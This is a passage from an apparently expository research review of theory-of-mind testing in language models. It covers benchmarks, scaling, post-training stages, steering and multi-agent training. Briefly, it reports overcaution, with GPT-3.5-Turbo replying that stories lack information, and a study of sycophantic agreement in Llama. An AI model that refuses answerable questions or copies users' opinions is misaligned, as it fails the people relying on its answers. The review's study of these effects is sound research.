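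When Trott and colleagues ran the same passages on 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%. People also showed the bias that "thinks" produces, and its size in people was within the range for the models. The effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any model. The statistics of text could therefore explain the human bias about "thinks", but these results give no sign that those statistics could explain all of people's sensitivity to knowledge.

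A false-belief score can be badly misleading without its control, as results from another benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, show. It is a set of reworded stories in the same style as Sean's. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints scores on it that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

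| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 28 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 46 |

The last column shows how much more often a model names the original location when the character missed the move than when the character saw it, assuming that every wrong answer names the other location. A model that always names the same location scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. With more effort, o3-mini gained 37 points on false beliefs and lost 37 on true ones. It became more inclined to attribute a false belief but no better at telling when someone had one. Anyone who saw only its 99.5% on false beliefs would think it had nearly mastered the task. Extra effort did help o1, mostly by improving its answers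 on true beliefs.

### Predicting a partner without responding to them

A model could pass all 192 passages and still ignore its partner when it has to act. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner during an interaction by responding rationally to their behaviour.

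They define a measure for each. The literal measure is a distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted, which in their experiments is the percentage of moves it predicted wrongly. The functional measure is regret, the reward that the model missed over T rounds:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best possible response to that partner would have earned.

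Models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is always paper, so a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.97, hardly better than random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the best of the language models in this first experiment, predicted moves almost as well and had a regret of 0.54. A simple learning program that only kept track of past moves and rewards had a regret of 0.08.

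Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock 50 times in a row. The high prediction scores are weak evidence of insight into the opponent, because continuing a sequence of "rock, rock, rock" is easy text prediction and requires no such insight.

All three sizes of Llama-2 predicted their opponents less accurately after instruction tuning, yet played better, as measured by lower regret. For the 70B model, prediction accuracy fell to 92.1% and regret fell to 0.86. The margins of error for regret overlap, so the improvement in play may be due to chance. If the improvement is real, instruction tuning may teach a model to respond to its partner without making it better at predicting them, which would support only half of the 2023 proposal.

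Riemer and colleagues also give a way to check whether a task can reveal adaptation, which is to measure how far the best response to one partner falls short of the best possible score against other partners. Paper, the best response to rock, falls short by 0 points against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, an average of 1. If the same response is best for every partner, as with the bicycle assistant whose users are all experts, the average is 0 and the task can't show whether a model adapts.

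*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap, because a model's stated predictions about its partner's actions don't reliably indicate how the model itself will act.

### Knowing what Mary knows

A similar gap appears with stories, between questions about what a character knows and questions about the behaviour that follows from it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories about everyday situations. Language models drafted 3,600 of them, three human annotators checked them, and the 1,147 that passed every check form the benchmark. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was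 reasonable. Every story has the same three kinds of question.

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that shoppers can't see into a closed can. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
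| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models in the results, almost always correctly identified that the character was unaware, but it often predicted that she would behave as if she knew. Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent across the three questions.

Three of the older models were also tested with prompts meant to close the gap. Telling the models to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and no model's judgement score reached 40%. Adding the model's own answer about awareness to the prompt worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgement. Claude could evidently use the information when the prompt included it, and its main weakness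 was not bringing it up unprompted.

A habit of caution might explain some of the errors. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox and doesn't know there is a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. That would be good advice from someone who knew about the snake, and training an assistant to keep people safe could make such answers more likely.

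The main character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so the right answer about awareness is always "no", and the 98.5% score could reflect a habit of saying no. For the behaviour question, the model chooses between two actions, which makes the drop from 98.5% to 64.4% more informative than the awareness score alone. Predicting what Mary will do is still literal theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' sense, because the model doesn't have to do anything in response to her.

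### Tests with a partner

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) puts the model in a game where it can fetch keys for a simulated partner who wants to reach a gem on a grid of locked doors. In one scenario, the partner walks to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem he seems to want is behind that door and a yellow one, so the helpful response is to bring both keys.

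In the 20 scenarios, the instruction is clear in eight, leaves out something important in six, and is ambiguous in the other six. Saad and colleagues compared three language models with 52 people in the role of the helper, measuring whether the helper identified the partner's goal and how good its actions and plan were. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people when their prompts included seven worked examples of the reasoning. This was more help than the people had, since they received only two walkthroughs. A separate version of the test gave the models those same two walkthroughs.

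This is the most encouraging result for the idea that models can use what they infer about a partner. But the model has to infer the partner's goal from his words and movements, and in the example both can see the whole grid. A model could therefore do well here and still give the traveller the wrong reply, because the right one depends on what she has missed. Saad and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent's theory-of-mind capabilities helped its human teammates understand it but did not improve the team's results.

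In the board game Decrypto, a player gives clues to secret words that her teammates can see and her opponents can't. The clues have to be clear enough for her teammates but too vague for her opponents, who hear every clue and gradually work out the words, so she has to consider what each side knows. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) turned the game into a test in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*. They found that language models played worse than both people and simple programs based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar lists.

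Those simple programs succeeded, so similarity between words is evidently enough to play fairly well. A good score therefore wouldn't show that a model tracks what its opponents know, and a poor score might only mean that the model is bad at choosing clues. To test three theory-of-mind abilities more directly, Lupu and colleagues built versions of two classic cognitive-science experiments into the game. *EnactToM* (2026) is a newer benchmark of functional theory of mind for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment.

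### Which older scores no longer hold

In 2023, most of the models that van Duijn and colleagues tested did worse than children aged seven to ten. De Haan and colleagues gave the same tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All but Grok got full marks on Sally-Anne stories, the standard false-belief stories about a moved object, including versions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 also got full marks on the Strange Stories, which involve lies, sarcasm and double bluffs. The 2023 scores therefore no longer describe what leading models can do on these tests. GPT-5 has since been overtaken too, so newer models may not share its failures on SimpleToM and in the next experiment.

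De Haan and colleagues then wrote new stories based on small changes that had made GPT-3.5 fail. Almost every model still failed when a container was transparent or when objects were placed on top of things instead of inside them. In one story of the second kind, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, but Claude described the story as "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary and answered that he would look on the chest. GPT-5 earned half marks on the two versions of the transparent container, and all other scores for these two changes were zero.

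Claude seems to have relied on the surface cue in the traveller test, recognising a familiar type of story and giving the answer that usually goes with it. De Haan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think that people solve these stories by picturing the scene, which makes the change obvious, while a language model has to work out from words alone that a flower on a suitcase is visible. If they are right, Claude's problem was with objects and sight lines, and it might have reasoned correctly about Adu if it had realised that he could see the flower. A researcher could check by asking Claude whether the flower is visible from the door.

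### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues separate two standards, and the stricter one requires a model to reach correct answers by the kind of computation people use. Even a perfect set of answers would not be enough to meet it. Psychologists test whether a child or an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot with the instruction "if there is a red dot in view, move an arm to the forehead". The robot would pass, but that wouldn't mean that it recognised itself or that the test was worthless for children.

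Researchers disagree about how people work out each other's mental states. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and wants lead to actions, and work backwards from what they see. They may imagine what would make them act that way themselves. Or they may read mental states fairly directly from visible features. A model that relied on surface features would not be doing what the first account describes, but it might come close to the last.

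Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a skill carries over to situations that follow the same principle but look different. In AGENT, one of the benchmarks they favour, a system might learn from scenes in which someone crosses a bridge to avoid walking around a pit. The test scenes show someone going through a hole in a barrier to avoid walking around it. Hu and colleagues also advise using open models that stay fixed, because companies can train a closed model on published test questions it got wrong, which raises its score without changing how it reasons.

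Riemer and colleagues think the computation matters less. A model might predict its partner from something that always accompanies the partner's real reasons, and they see no practical difference as long as the predictions are right. They want a model to adapt, whether or not it explicitly represents anyone's mind. The disagreement matters in practice only when one occurs without the other, as when the traveller's brother opens her alert. A test with enough such cases is useful to both sides, because a model that passes it adapts well and has few shortcuts left to rely on.

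Trott and colleagues describe a view they call axiomatic rejection, which holds that no behaviour could show that a language model attributes beliefs. On this view, models can't attribute beliefs because they lack bodies and a social life, so any test they pass must be flawed. Trott and colleagues endorse neither this view nor its opposite. They suggest crediting a model with the ability if it behaves consistently across a wide range of experiments, provided we would do the same for people.

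### When the wording is to blame

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to other minds. Children usually see a false-belief story acted out with dolls, while a language model reads someone's account of it. Hu and colleagues argue that this changes the task, as with the "chocolate" label on the transparent bag of popcorn. In another of their examples, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" primes the reader to expect someone to be confused, so a model that relies on this hint will wrongly answer that the engineer expects video.

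Shapira and colleagues, who wrote the story, suspect that training for cooperation makes models more prone to this mistake. In a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered stories, but language models did significantly worse than people. Hu and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that people may be better at setting such hints aside when they know they are being tested.

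The objection is strong for the hard drive and the bag of popcorn, but it doesn't explain why a model that repeatedly predicts rock correctly fails to play paper. It applies partly to SimpleToM. A model reads the same two sentences before every question and answers the first question correctly, so the story can't have misled it about what Mary knows. But a story that opens with mouldy chips suggests that the mould will matter, which could lead a model to predict that Mary reports it.

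Hu and colleagues recommend stating what else a test demands, adding controls for those demands, and measuring how people do on the same items. They accept that a stricter standard is reasonable when a model will deal with users it could harm. Users' written messages to assistants also contain misleading emphasis, so assistants need to be able to cope with it.

Paired versions of a story reduce much of the problem, because a hint that appears in both can't explain a difference in the model's predictions. SimpleToM's story about Mary lacks a second version in which a shop assistant warns her about the mould before she reaches the cashier. Both versions would draw attention to the mould, but Mary should report it only if she has been warned. A model that expected her to report it in both would be following the hint, while one that changed its prediction with the warning would be taking account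 of what she knows.

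## What post-training changes in a base model

To find out whether cooperative training improves mental-state modelling, researchers have to test the same model before and after that training, because a score from the finished assistant alone can't show which stage of training produced it. In 2023, van Duijn and colleagues had only one clear before-and-after pair. Since then, several developers have released base and tuned versions of the same models, and a few have also released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

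### The comparison with children

Van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 language models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. Four were base models (Falcon, LLaMA, GPT-davinci and BLOOM). The other seven, which included Falcon-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had gone through instruction tuning. The researchers used three tests:

- Sally-Anne stories. The first-order version is the usual story of a moved object, here a ball. The second-order version asks what Sally believes about Anne's belief, in a story about an ice-cream van that changes places.
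- Strange Stories. In one of the seven, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and tells her parents she is happy with them. The participant has to say whether this is true and why she said it.
- Imposing Memory. These are longer stories with true-or-false questions. Some ask only about facts, and others about nested beliefs, such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew" where a shop was.

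The 37 younger children took the first two tests and the 36 older ones took the third. On the first two, a correct answer earned one point and a good explanation earned up to two more. The researchers rewrote these stories, some lightly and some completely, so that models could not rely on having read them before.

Averaged over the tests, no base model reached the children's level, and the models that approached or passed it were all large and tuned. The 2023 proposal is an attempt to explain this gap. Results on individual tests were more mixed. Three of the four base models beat the children on first-order Sally-Anne stories. On Imposing Memory, nearly all the tuned models also scored below the children, and only GPT-4 did consistently well. The children's Sally-Anne scores were low (0.45 out of 1 on the first-order story and 0.225 on the second-order one), probably because they had to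 read from a screen and type an explanation.

The two groups of models also took different versions of the tests. Tuned models answered much the same questions as the children. Base models tend to continue a text instead of answering questions, so they completed sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". In the Sally-Anne tests, tuned models had to justify their own answers, while base models were given the correct answer to justify, which favoured the base models. But explanations were worth two thirds of the points, and a base model that had followed the story could still lose those points by going off topic.

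The test format can matter a lot. GPT-3 did badly on Sally-Anne stories in this study, which asked it open questions, but Kosinski had reported much better results when the model completed sentences.

Falcon and Falcon-Instruct, the only clear pair of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, give the proposal little support. Even GPT-4 scored well below the children on the most heavily rewritten second-order stories, but base Falcon did not. Falcon-Instruct failed every second-order question. One 7-billion-parameter model tested on a few stories is weak evidence either way. Outsiders couldn't tell what "instruction tuning" had involved for the strongest models because the companies had not disclosed it.

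Another early comparison fits the proposal poorly. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) tested two OpenAI models that differed mainly in their last stage of training. Davinci-2 had supervised fine-tuning, and Davinci-3 was an upgrade of it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study gave both models 16 stories about beliefs and 16 about outdated pictures, such as a photocopied floor plan that lacks a door someone later added to the original. The picture stories have a similar logic but don't involve anyone's beliefs.

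With no help in the prompt, newer models did better on the picture stories but worse on the belief stories, where Davinci-2 got about 68% right, Davinci-3 about 63%, and the more heavily tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo about 50%. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors were replies that the story didn't contain enough information. Two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step raised Davinci-3 to 83% and GPT-3.5-Turbo to 91%, but the same kind of help didn't improve Davinci-2's score. Preference training may therefore have made these models both more cautious and better at using examples, and a comparison that used only one type of prompt would have shown only one of these effects.

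### Seventeen open models take the same test

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same test in the same format. They ran the 192 passages about characters like Sean and Anna on 17 open models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They counted as each model's answer whichever of the two locations it assigned the higher probability as the next word. They also searched the published training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI develops openly, and did not find the passages there.

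In a regression predicting whether a model answers an item correctly, instruct versions did better than base models (β = 0.33, 95% credible interval 0.07 to 0.57), and so did reasoning versions (β = 0.74, 95% credible interval 0.10 to 1.39). These coefficients are changes in log-odds. If a base model gets 60% of items right, they imply about 68% for the instruct version and 76% for the reasoning version.

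The gains were uneven. Base models do badly on false-belief stories with an implicit cue ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). Instruction tuning reduced this weakness by 0.37. Reasoning training increased it by 1.09 and also lowered performance on true-belief stories by 0.93.

The coefficients make most sense if the regression's baseline is a base model's performance on explicit false-belief stories, where the character holds a false belief and the question includes the word "thinks". The "overall" gain of 0.74 from reasoning training would then apply only to those stories. On implicit false-belief stories, the coefficients would be added, so instruct versions would gain 0.70 (0.33 + 0.37) and reasoning versions would lose 0.35 (0.74 − 1.09). A base model that gets 40% of these items right would rise to about 57% with instruction tuning and fall to about 32% with reasoning training. Kouwenhoven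 and colleagues come to a similar view, that reasoning training specialises models for explicit false-belief stories and makes them less robust elsewhere.

De Haan and colleagues are more positive about reasoning models, which they found more robust to changes in wording. Different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Their models could reason at length before answering, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked only at the next word, before a model could do any reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning training makes a model more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than giving it a new kind of theory of mind. They cite earlier work in which this training mainly helped models reach solutions that their base versions could already produce.

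We can't learn much about cooperation from either result, because reasoning training involves no listener. If anything, the regression supports the 2023 proposal, because performance on the weakest kind of item improved with training that rewards helpful replies but not with training that rewards checkable answers.

Results for a larger set of models seem to contradict this. Among the 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested, instruction tuning did not reliably predict accuracy or how closely a model's preferences followed people's answers across passages. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B were among the best performers. However, this analysis averaged each model's accuracy over every kind of passage, so if tuning helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones, the two effects would partly cancel. An improvement of a few points would also be easy to miss among models that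 differ so much in size and family.

### What the word "thinks" does

The uneven gains come from the wording of each story's last sentence. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that explicit cues there helped models on false-belief stories and hurt them on true-belief stories. This interaction between the cue and the character's knowledge was one of the largest effects in the regression (β = 2.07). It was strongest in base models, and instruction tuning weakened it.

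The accuracies below are for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training. Each percentage is based on 48 passages. "Sum minus 100" again measures how much the model's answers depend on what the character saw.

| Story and cue | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit (%) | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| True belief, implicit (%) | 77.1 | 100 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| Sum minus 100, implicit | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |
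| False belief, explicit (%) | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| True belief, explicit (%) | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| Sum minus 100, explicit | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |

The paper states in one place that explicit cues hurt performance on false beliefs, and in another that implicit cues are consistently harder. Its reported accuracies contradict the first claim at every model size. They also contradict the second claim for the two largest models, which do better overall with implicit cues.

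With an explicit cue, the 13B model gets 94% of false-belief stories right, but it also wrongly picks the original location in 81% of the stories where the character saw the move. With an implicit cue, its false-belief score is barely above chance, but its answers depend far more on what the character saw.

Larger models lose accuracy on true-belief stories, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that scale does not strictly help. The combined scores suggest a somewhat better result for scale. With implicit cues, sensitivity to what the character saw rises from almost nothing at 7B to 44 points at 13B and 58 at 32B. Larger models lean more towards the original location, but they also better distinguish characters who saw the move from those who didn't.

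Kouwenhoven and colleagues favour a pragmatic explanation. People tend to say "thinks" when they have doubts, so the word often marks a false belief, and a model trained on ordinary text may learn to expect one whenever the word appears.

They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it processes a text. They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct because the cue made such a large difference to its answers. For each pair of passages that differed only in the cue, they recorded the activations at the last word and subtracted the implicit version from the explicit one. This gave a "think vector" v. They then replaced the activations h with h + λv, where λ was 1 to add the vector or −1 to subtract it. For each story, they built v from the other 11 so that v couldn't contain information about that story.

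Adding the vector should make an implicit question produce the answers of an explicit one, although the words stay the same. These were the effects on accuracy at layers 10 to 12, where steering worked best:

| Story and cue | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit | Higher | Lower |
| False belief, explicit | Lower | Lower |
| True belief, implicit | Lower | Higher |
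| True belief, explicit | Little change | Higher |

Most of these results are consistent with the vector simply pushing the model towards the original location, whatever the character saw. The exception is the explicit false-belief story, where adding the vector should have done no harm but did. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that repeating a cue that is already present disrupts the model.

The experiment gives good evidence that the difference between the two wordings can cause the bias, which comparing scores could not show. It is less clear that the meaning of "thinks" is responsible, because the vector captures every difference between "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the", including the difference between a state and an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend trying more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". "Knows" would be especially useful, because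 it should not produce the bias if the bias comes from implied doubt.

The bias toward taking "thinks" as a sign of doubt was already there at the end of pre-training, and instruction tuning reduced it. This is some evidence against the idea that cooperative training makes models worse at belief tests by teaching them to read too much into a speaker's words. For this word, at least, the over-reading comes from text rather than from rewards for cooperation.

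### The order in which abilities appear

Checkpoints from pre-training show which abilities come first. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. OLMo 2 scored above 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens (the word pieces that models read), but it did not get above chance on false-belief stories until it had seen 12.5% of them.

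The paper describes the second figure as about 25 times the first, but the percentages imply 250 times. The first may be a slip for 0.5%, which would fit both the stated ratio and the appendix, where the model masters the grammar test within 25 billion of roughly four trillion tokens and needs at least 300 billion for the stories. Either way, the model masters the grammar test before the stories. Grammar scores also stayed high once they had risen, while false-belief scores went up and down throughout training.

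Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied a more specific requirement than grammar, keeping track of what happens in the story. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text. Neither size nor a large amount of text was enough alone to improve performance on false-belief stories. Pythia models stayed at or below chance at every size, up to 12 billion parameters, and the smallest OLMo 2 model did no better despite training on four trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, and they did so late in pre-training.

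For the situation questions, Rivière and colleagues added endings such as "At the end of the story, the book was in the" and "The person who moved the book to the basket was". OLMo 2 13B learned to answer questions about the object's location before it improved on false-belief questions, and it remained better at the location questions. We would expect this order if following events helps a model reason about beliefs.

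However, OLMo 2 13B made odd mistakes about the characters. Anna moves the book in every story, so she always knows where it is. Yet given the ending "Anna thinks the book is in the", the model still preferred the original location. It was more likely to answer as if Anna had missed the move when Sean had missed it. It was also poor at naming the person who first put the book away, and chose Anna when the answer was Sean. Rewording the questions did not remove this error.

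To work out that Sean has a false belief, a person has to know that Sean left the book in the box and that Anna moved it while he was away. The model answers many questions about Sean's belief correctly while getting these facts wrong. Some of its success may therefore come from a general impression that the story involves a mistaken belief, which then affects its answers about every character. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a "collection of overlapping sensitivities" rather than a single ability. They ran these extra tests on models before post-training, so we don't know whether assistant training helps a model track which character believes what.

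Rivière and colleagues report that OLMo 2 13B is 29.5% accurate on false beliefs with implicit cues, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 54.2%. The lower figure is an average over checkpoints from the whole of pre-training, including the long period when the model nearly always picked the object's real location. The higher figure comes from the last checkpoint, where Rivière and colleagues also found accuracy slightly above chance. Scoring contributes little to the gap, because both teams count the more probable location as the answer and Kouwenhoven and colleagues only add a correction for words that a model splits into pieces.

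Late in pre-training, the 13B model's accuracy on implicit false-belief stories rose suddenly while its accuracy on explicit true-belief stories dropped. A stronger tendency to answer with the original location would cause both changes, so it may explain part of the apparent gain in belief reasoning. That tendency can't explain the whole gain, because the model finished pre-training with 90% accuracy on implicit true-belief stories, where the original location is the wrong answer.

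### Which stage brings the gain

OLMo 2 also lets researchers separate the stages after pre-training. Mid-training on more specialised text comes first, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR.

Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model's accuracy barely changed across these stages when the cue was explicit. With implicit cues, it improved markedly on false-belief stories after fine-tuning and DPO. They consider these implicit-cue stories the most diagnostic items because the word "thinks" doesn't appear in them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement on false beliefs to fine-tuning and DPO, and found that smaller models benefited more.

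Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that post-training had little effect on true-belief stories for the 7B and 13B models. The 13B model's accuracy rose on false-belief stories without a matching loss on true-belief ones, so its answers came to depend more on what the character saw. Of the results on these stories, this one is closest to what the 2023 proposal predicts.

The pattern does not hold for the largest and smallest models. The 32B model gained the least accuracy on false beliefs and became clearly less accurate on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect it had learned the general structure of a false-belief story and applied it too readily. The 1B model lost accuracy on true beliefs with implicit cues. It had never scored above chance on false beliefs, and the researchers think cooperative training only confused it further.

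The distinction between "base" and "tuned" models is also imprecise. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes FLAN, a collection of datasets built for instruction tuning, so its released base model has already been trained on many instructions with answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no meaningful change in performance on the stories during mid-training. Training on text in instruction format, mixed with other specialised text, was apparently not enough to produce the gain.

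### Pragmatic competence across the same stages

If cooperative training develops both abilities, skill in communication should rise at these stages too. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured one part of that skill, which is understanding why a speaker chose particular words. In one test item, a man is leaving work on a Friday when a colleague asks him, "Are you going to the gym?" He might reply that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, or he might say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what the speaker intends with each and when someone would prefer it to the other.

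The researchers had GPT-4o write 1,298 such items with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked every item and kept the 650 that all three approved. They used each item twice, once with the two replies in each order, for a total of 1,300. They tested 22 models, giving the same prompt to base, fine-tuned and DPO versions. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten against the reference and, in a separate comparison, chose the better of two explanations from different training stages.

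Scores generally rose at each stage. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6, and DPO models mostly scored 8 or more. In the direct comparisons, the judge preferred the fine-tuned version to the base version in five of six model families and sizes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose base version won 56.7% of comparisons with its fine-tuned version. The judge preferred the DPO version to both of the others in all six.

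Base models have much of the ability to understand implied meaning before any tuning. Yu and colleagues repeated an older yes-or-no test of this ability, on which the base version of GPT-3 had scored 57.7% in 2023. OLMo 2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%. The older study had found that only models tuned on example instructions did well, but that no longer holds because pre-training has improved.

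The judge's scores broadly match human ratings, but they may partly reflect how well a model writes. Two trained annotators rated 150 explanations and 150 pairs. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.65 to 0.85, and agreement on pairs was moderate to substantial (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.56 and 0.73). However, the task is to write an explanation, and preference training teaches models to write explanations that people like. A base model may identify the gym reply as a joke but explain it clumsily. The reference texts also come from a tuned assistant, so a model with similar training may resemble them in style as well as substance.

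A more basic problem is that this test overlaps with the belief tests. Yu and colleagues had the judge sort winning explanations into three types, and the most common was "cognitive-pragmatic", meaning the explanation identified the speaker's underlying goal. Inferring a goal is already a form of mental-state modelling. The test also concerns two characters in a written dialogue, and the model doesn't have to make a partner understand anything. If scores on this test and on false-belief tests rise together, part of the reason may be that both measure how well a model reads stories about people.

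### What shared timing can show about cause

Three sizes of OLMo 2 appear in both kinds of study, which makes a rough side-by-side comparison possible.

| OLMo 2 size | Fine-tuned preferred to base (%) | DPO preferred to base (%) | False-belief stories after post-training | True-belief stories after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73 | 89 | Some gain | Little change |
| 13B | 72 | About 90 | Gain, mainly with implicit cues | Little change |
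| 32B | 43 | 86 | Smallest change | Clear loss |

At 7B and 13B, pragmatic explanation and belief tracking improve over the same stages. The 32B results suggest that better pragmatic explanations don't guarantee better belief tracking. The judge much preferred the DPO model's explanations of what speakers mean, yet post-training left the model worse at recognising when a character knows the truth. False-belief scores had little room to rise at this size, but true-belief scores had plenty.

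The agreement at the smaller sizes is weak evidence that one ability causes the other. Fine-tuning and DPO change many things at once, including how a model handles questions, how long it writes and how cautious it is, so any two skills they improve will appear to rise together. The outdated floor plan from the 2023 experiments would be a useful control. If post-training raised scores on outdated pictures as much as on outdated beliefs, the gain would have little to do with modeling minds. None of the three stage-by-stage studies includes this comparison.

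Timing is better for ruling out causes than for establishing them, because a cause can't come after its effect. OLMo 2 13B already had a 44-point sensitivity to what a character saw at the end of pre-training, before anyone had rewarded it for helpful replies, so that much sensitivity doesn't require cooperative training. Some of the later gain comes during supervised fine-tuning, when the model has no listener. Pressure to coordinate with a listener can't directly explain that part of the gain, although the people or models that wrote the example replies may have been under such pressure.

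The results also suggest that post-training partly builds an ability and partly brings one out. If tuned models were only better at answering questions, reading next-word probabilities should have removed their advantage. They kept a modest one, much smaller than the 2023 gap would suggest. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also supports a mixture of the two. It examines attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and identifies those involved in picking up an opinion the user has stated. Most of the strongest heads were the same in the base and instruct versions, but the strongest in the early group had more than twice the effect in the instruct version. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism for handling a user's stated view that the model had already learned from text prediction,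 though copying a stated opinion is much easier than inferring an unstated belief.

To establish a cause, researchers have to vary the training, for example by training one copy of a base model to communicate with partners and giving another copy an equal amount of training in mathematics.

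## Language models trained by communicating with each other

In multi-agent training, researchers can reward a model for being understood. They also control what each agent sees, so they can check what the model's partners could have known. Most of this work uses games in which players hold different information and have to talk to win. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded listening and speaking separately, so their experiment shows most clearly what each reward teaches.

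### A game of finding the impostor

They wrote a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or vote the impostor out. The impostor wins by killing crewmates until they no longer outnumber it. Players see only who is in their own room and who is entering or leaving it, and a crewmate who is doing a task sees nothing. The crewmates therefore have different evidence.

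When a player reports a body, a discussion begins. Every living player speaks twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens, and then they vote on whom to eject. Before the discussion and between messages, the program surveys each living crewmate on whom they would vote for and records the probability of each answer. These surveys don't affect the game, but the training uses them.

All the players run on RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters in the main experiments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the crewmates get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a reward for completed tasks. A crewmate can learn very little from these rewards about whether its messages helped. It can vote correctly and lose, or vote for the wrong player and win because the others voted correctly.

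### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

To teach listening, Sarkar and colleagues added a penalty for failing to identify the impostor in the surveys:

listening loss = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is the real impostor, τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far, and π(q | τ) is the probability that it would vote for q. The loss is 1.39 if the crewmate gives the real impostor a probability of 0.25, and 0.22 if it gives 0.8. The game supplies the impostor's identity, so the method needs no examples of human discussion.

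There is no correct answer to copy when a model learns to speak. The speaking reward is instead the change in what the crewmates believe:

B_t = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ)

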